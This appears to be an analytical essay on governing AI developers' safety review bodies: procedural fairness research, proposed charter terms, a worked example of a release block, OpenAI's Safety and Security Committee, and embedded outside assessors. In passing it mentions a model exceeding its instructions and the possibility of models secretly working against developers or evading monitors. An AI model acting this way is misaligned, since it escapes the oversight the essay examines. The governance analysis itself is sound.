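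The public's reaction to an internal veto is hard to predict. People who distrust a company may distrust any committee it appoints, or they may welcome anyone who can restrain its managers. A pollster could test this by describing the same three-month block to three groups, with the same reasons and harm to patients, and telling one group that the chief executive ordered it, another that an internal committee did, and the third that a regulator did.

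### Whether a fair hearing helps the person who loses

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied people who had more at stake than poll respondents do. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) reports his telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and with 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and whether they felt they ought to obey the authorities. About 650 had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and he asked them how well things had turned out and whether the procedure had been fair.

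People who thought the procedure was fair respected the police and the courts more afterwards, even if they had lost. Their view of the procedure affected this respect more than the outcome did. They judged a procedure partly by whether they had been able to state their case and whether officials seemed honest and unbiased and treated them politely. People who saw the authorities as legitimate in the first interview were more likely to report obeying the law a year later.

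Differences in study design may explain why Tyler's findings seem to contradict those of Pan and colleagues, who found that the outcome mattered most. Tyler's respondents had gone through the procedures they judged, while Pan's participants read a short description of who had decided about someone else's post. Pan and colleagues varied the decider but not how carefully it listened or explained its decisions, so their experiment could not measure the benefit of a good hearing.

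A weakness of Tyler's study is that people may call a procedure fair because they already respect the authorities. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep found that people who thought they had been treated fairly were more likely to obey the law, but found little good evidence that fairer treatment was the cause.

Experiments give better evidence on whether being heard makes a procedure seem fairer. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set work goals for students. Some could give their opinion before the researchers set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke when it was too late to change the goal still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

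The closest research to a blocked chief executive's situation is on managers of foreign subsidiaries, who often have to carry out strategies that head office chose over their objections. W. Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne (1993) found that these managers reported complying more fully when they thought head office had decided fairly. They considered a process fair if managers could challenge head office's views and head office knew the local situation, explained its decisions and treated subsidiaries consistently. An AI developer's review body could do all of this. The SSC's questions before its final review may already give OpenAI's managers something like a hearing, which might partly explain why Kolter met no pushback.

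The effect may be weaker at an AI developer. Kim and Mauborgne relied on managers' own reports of their compliance, and head office could dismiss managers who refused. A review body usually cannot dismiss the chief executive, who may be able to persuade the directors to weaken the body. She may also believe that patients will die if the product is blocked. Pan and colleagues cite research on courts in which strong moral convictions made people's views of legitimacy depend more on the outcome. A good hearing may therefore do less to win acceptance when both sides think lives are at stake than when they disagree about a launch date.

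A committee could also exploit the effect that Lind, Kanfer and Earley found by deciding in private to block a product and then inviting the chief executive to speak. She might accept the first block more readily after speaking, but this would not give the committee any better right to impose it. By the third block, she would probably have noticed that her comments made no difference.

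## Proposed charter terms and how existing bodies measure up

A company that wants its executives to accept it when a review body blocks a product decision can include in the body's charter a fair hearing, limits on what the body may block, and a way to correct its mistakes. Design proposals help identify terms that would answer the objection that reviewers are unaccountable, and compliance reviews help establish whether a particular body has those terms. Neither tests whether the terms prevent harm.

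### Five choices for an ethics board

Jonas Schuett, who led the 2023 survey of experts, also wrote *How to design an AI ethics board* with Reuel and Carlier that year. The guide divides the problem into five choices.

1. Responsibilities: the board might oversee releases, for example, or review the company's risk management in general, or receive reports from whistleblowers.
2. Legal structure: a separate organisation under contract is more independent. A board of employees finds things out more easily, but management can disband it.
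3. Membership: the company has to decide who appoints the members, how they leave, and how much time they give. Axon's first ethics board held only two official meetings a year.
4. Decision making: a board that needs too many members present may be unable to act, and one that meets only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency.
5. Resources: members need information, outside experts and money. A company that pays several years in advance has less leverage over them.

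Schuett and his co-authors thought that giving a board power to bind the company would probably reduce risk more and make the company's commitment more credible. They also expected many companies to refuse, and noted that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer. These obstacles make a binding board hard to get, but they don't show that having one would be wrong. The guide focuses on reducing risk. It raises the possibility of a central organisation overseeing the boards of several companies, but otherwise leaves open who should oversee a powerful ethics board.

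They considered it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. That is true of a board of employees, but Delaware law lets a committee of directors, which is also internal, use the full board's powers.

In a separate 2023 paper, Schuett argued for an internal audit team, which most experts in his survey supported. The team would check on the directors' behalf whether the company's risk management works. He acknowledged that it would cost money and slow some work down, and that there was little empirical evidence of its benefits. An audit team has no veto, so it doesn't raise the same objection as a review body. It could still have helped at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, for instance by telling directors that the company's monitors were not running on its hacking evaluations. Schuett and colleagues expected internal auditors and outside assurance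 firms to be an ethics board's most objective sources, because managers' reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' too pessimistic.

### Terms that limit what reviewers can do

Before planning a launch, a chief executive needs to know which decisions require approval. A charter could give the review body a defined scope, such as any release, internal use or test of a model above a stated level of biological or cyber capability. A fixed list of capabilities will miss new dangers. OpenAI's three tracked categories, for example, did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions. Management can also get around the list by calling a new model a minor update. Letting the body rule on disputed cases would prevent this, but the body could then expand its own scope.

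Limiting the grounds for overruling a decision to safety bars members from holding back a model because they dislike its politics or the customer. But reviewers who may count only the harm from a release will ignore patients who die waiting for it. A better clause would let them count deaths and injuries from delay but not lost revenue. A member with another motive can still present her objection as a safety concern, though this is harder if she has to name the harm and explain how the release would cause it.

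The standard of review sets how much executives have to prove. A demanding standard takes more work to apply because the body has to check the evidence as well as the reasoning. It also gives managers an incentive to repeat a test until they like the result. If a model that ought to fail has a 20% chance of passing any one run, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. The charter should therefore require management to report every run.

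Without a deadline, a review body can block a release by doing nothing. But a deadline forces members to decide some cases before they understand them, and the charter has to specify what happens if they miss it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, managers have an incentive to send an incomplete file and wait. Starting the review period only when the file is complete prevents this, but then reviewers can delay a release indefinitely by asking for more data. Allowing one extension of fixed length seems a reasonable compromise.

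### Terms that make reviewers answerable and hard to intimidate

If reviewers have to give written reasons, the chief executive can correct a factual mistake and the directors can see whether similar models get similar treatment. Reasons take time to write, and someone who later sues the company may use them against it. Nervous members may therefore use a stock phrase like "insufficient evidence of safety", which meets the requirement without explaining the decision. Requiring them to state what result would lift the block makes it much harder to rely on such phrases.

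Schuett and colleagues suggested letting the directors override an ethics board's decision if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board. A unanimous block would then be harder to override than a narrow one. A named person whom the owners can dismiss should also have to sign the reasons for an override and take responsibility for the risk. The drawback of allowing overrides is that directors are most likely to use them when the most money is at stake. The charter should also specify which officer must sign, such as the chair of the board of directors, because an unscrupulous chief executive could otherwise get a junior officer to do it.

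Members will probably block fewer decisions if they can lose their seats for doing so. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. This rule would also protect members with poor judgment. Directors can still let a troublesome member's term lapse or add enough new members to outvote her. Limiting members to one term and fixing the number of seats would prevent both.

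Part-time members are easy to mislead, because management can delay a document or hide an important result in a long one. Staff who work only for the review body and can open the test records themselves would catch some of this. But they would cost money, and more people would know dangerous details. Managers could also still keep things from them by settling awkward questions in conversations that leave no record.

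The public also needs some information to judge the body. An immediate announcement might reveal an unreleased product to rivals or a weakness to attackers, so the charter could require a report after, say, six months. By then it is too late for outsiders to object to the decision itself. A company can also meet the requirement by reporting only the number of blocks, unless the charter requires each entry to include the grounds, the votes and the length of the delay.

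### An invented block from filing to release

Suppose the company in the imagined March release had adopted all these terms. Its charter forbids release if the filters miss more than one dangerous request in a thousand, and management must prove that the filters meet this limit. The four reviewers have 21 days to decide after receiving a complete file. A board of nine directors can override them.

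1. On 1 February, management files a test in which the filters missed one of 2,000 requests. The reviewers' staff find three more runs of the same size in the records, with four, five and six misses. Management adds these on 8 February, and the clock starts.
2. Together the four runs show 16 misses in 8,000 requests, or two in a thousand. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, a total this high would turn up less than 1% of the time.
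3. On 19 February, the chief executive argues her case and brings a doctor from one of the waiting hospitals. The reviewers may not consider the company's lost sales, but they do consider the patients.
4. On 26 February, they vote three to one for a block. Their written reasons say that it will end when the filters miss no more than three of 8,000 new requests, which would give 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. The block lapses on 31 May unless they renew it. The dissenter writes that hospitals could safely use the model now if the company checked who had access.
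5. The chief executive takes up the dissenter's idea and proposes supervised access for the hospitals. On 10 March, the reviewers agree unanimously.
6. On 16 March, she asks the directors to override the rest of the block. Three quarters of the reviewers voted for it, so she needs seven of the nine directors. She gets six.
7. On 14 May, the improved filters miss two of 8,000 new requests. The general release follows on 17 May, 11 weeks late. In November, the company publishes the votes and the reasons but not the details about the virus.

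If one more director had supported her, the chair would have had to sign a statement accepting a known failure rate twice the company's limit. The chair might have done so, perhaps believing that the competitor's model would give the same help anyway once it came out in April. But it would later have been clear who had taken the risk and why.

The chief executive lost 11 weeks of general sales and may still think the reviewers were wrong. But she has less reason to call the block arbitrary, since she knew the limit when she set the launch date, saw the evidence against her and won early access for the hospitals. The terms do much less for the strangers at risk. Nobody asked them what limit they wanted, and some might have wanted one in a million.

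### How OpenAI's committee measures up

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has real power, but few of these terms are publicly documented for it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, and Encode examined the committee in September 2026 as part of their Not For Private Gain review of OpenAI's 2025 commitments to the attorneys general. Both groups are critics of OpenAI's restructuring, but they rated the company compliant on five of 20 commitments and presumed that it was complying with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise.

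They rated one of the five, the SSC's power to require safeguards or halt a release, as compliant because Kolter testified about two requested delays. That rating is rather generous to OpenAI, since he described no pushback to the requests.

| Term | What OpenAI has made public about the SSC |
|---|---|
| Defined scope | "Safety and security", without a definition |
| Grounds limited to safety | Largely, through its remit and its duty to the mission |
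| Standard of review | None |
| Deadline | None |
| Written reasons | No requirement |
| Override with reasons on the record | No rule |
| Protection from dismissal for a decision | None |
| Independent staff and information | No known staff; the chair may observe the PBC board's meetings |
| Delayed public reporting | No requirement for the committee; the PBC must report each year on its mission |

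Some of the missing terms may be in the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, or in the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Until OpenAI publishes both documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has good rules or invents them case by case.

The review's most practical criticism concerned staff. All the SSC's members are part-time directors, and the reviewers found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the business, although it had announced several hires for its grant programmes. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Under an agreement that OpenAI has not published, the PBC must supply the nonprofit with personnel and resources at no charge, so it may be lending the committee staff whom outsiders don't know about. But those staff would still depend on the PBC's management for their careers, so the committee would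 still lack independent staff.

When asked in *Musk v. Altman* whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. His answer suggests that he expects most of the safety work, and hence most of the SSC's information, to come from the company that the SSC is supposed to check. Given the question, it doesn't prove that he had forgotten the SSC.

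The reviewers also objected that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together and avoids "fragmented governance". This has some merit, because directors on both boards learn about a planned release early. However, the overlap also removes much of the difference in incentives that makes a second approval useful. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to both boards. According to the review, both companies are significant enough customers of OpenAI to feature on its website.

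### What changed after the review

OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He joins the PBC's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He will keep his government post but take no part there in model evaluations or anything involving OpenAI.

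*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, conceded that the appointment met the requirement but called it the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. The proportion is better on the SSC. If its four earlier members have stayed, two of the five now owe no duty to the PBC's investors, though the other three can still outvote them.

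Christiano seems likely to be an outspoken member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own committee would have to publish a good deal to meet that standard.

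The PBC must report on its mission at least once a year, and OpenAI's first report would be an obvious place to start. Not For Private Gain asked that it explain what "safety and security" covers, what staff and money the SSC gets, and when the SSC has used its powers. OpenAI had not published the report by September, some weeks before the deadline. Later news coverage does not appear to mention one, though that is weak evidence that OpenAI missed the deadline.

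### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four research organisations would send "embedded assessors" to work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reported that the assessors would get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI said the programme also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

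Zvi Mowshowitz quoted many of the terms on his blog, thezvi. They differ a good deal between the four.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
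| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's publication rights are the clearest. It will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

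OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) also includes a protocol for oversight and dispute resolution. Under Apollo's terms, a dispute over confirming what an employee said can end with OpenAI keeping the information private and Apollo telling the public that OpenAI withheld it. A review body's charter could usefully borrow this rule, because a company that withholds too much could then not do so secretly.

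Critics complained that OpenAI had promised much more, since Sam Altman had pledged in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before holding substantive conversations with employees it has not approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI can in many cases approve members of the assessors' teams, and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these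 restrictions come from the announcements.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The access OpenAI has granted still falls well short of Altman's pledge, which included none of these limits, though some restrictions are sensible because an assessor who could copy anything would be a security risk. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled asking colleagues why auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it publicly. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three over how they shared information with outside safety researchers, so they have a grievance but also direct knowledge of the subject.

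Mowshowitz also noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is a more important point for comparing the assessors with a review body. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A study of one training run might explain how the models misbehaved, but it would not show who had decided to keep testing them.

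### Whether reporting alone avoids the objection

An assessor who can only report doesn't overrule anyone. Managers still decide on the release and answer for it, and directors, courts and the public can judge them on better information. The objection to unelected reviewers therefore applies only weakly to the embedded assessors. It would apply more strongly if a company or a regulator began to treat a good report as a condition of release, because the assessor would then have something close to a veto without a charter to limit it.

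But a report can come too late. Apollo's team has four months, and OpenAI could release several models in that time. If Apollo found in the third month that a model had learned to evade its monitors, it could warn OpenAI and eventually tell the public, but the agreement as announced gives it no power to stop the model's use. A warning may be enough for a fault that engineers can fix afterwards, but if a model could help start an epidemic, somebody has to be able to act on the warning before the release.

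Time also limits what assessors can find. Mother Jones reported that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, although they rated the agents' judgement well below that of human researchers. Four months is much better, but the SSC's part-time members would struggle to do the same work between meetings.

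The two arrangements could offset each other's weaknesses. If OpenAI required the assessors to send urgent findings directly to the SSC, the committee would get evidence that management had not prepared, and the assessors' warnings would reach people who can halt a release. The committee would still have to give management its reasons for a block, but it could base them on evidence that outsiders had checked.
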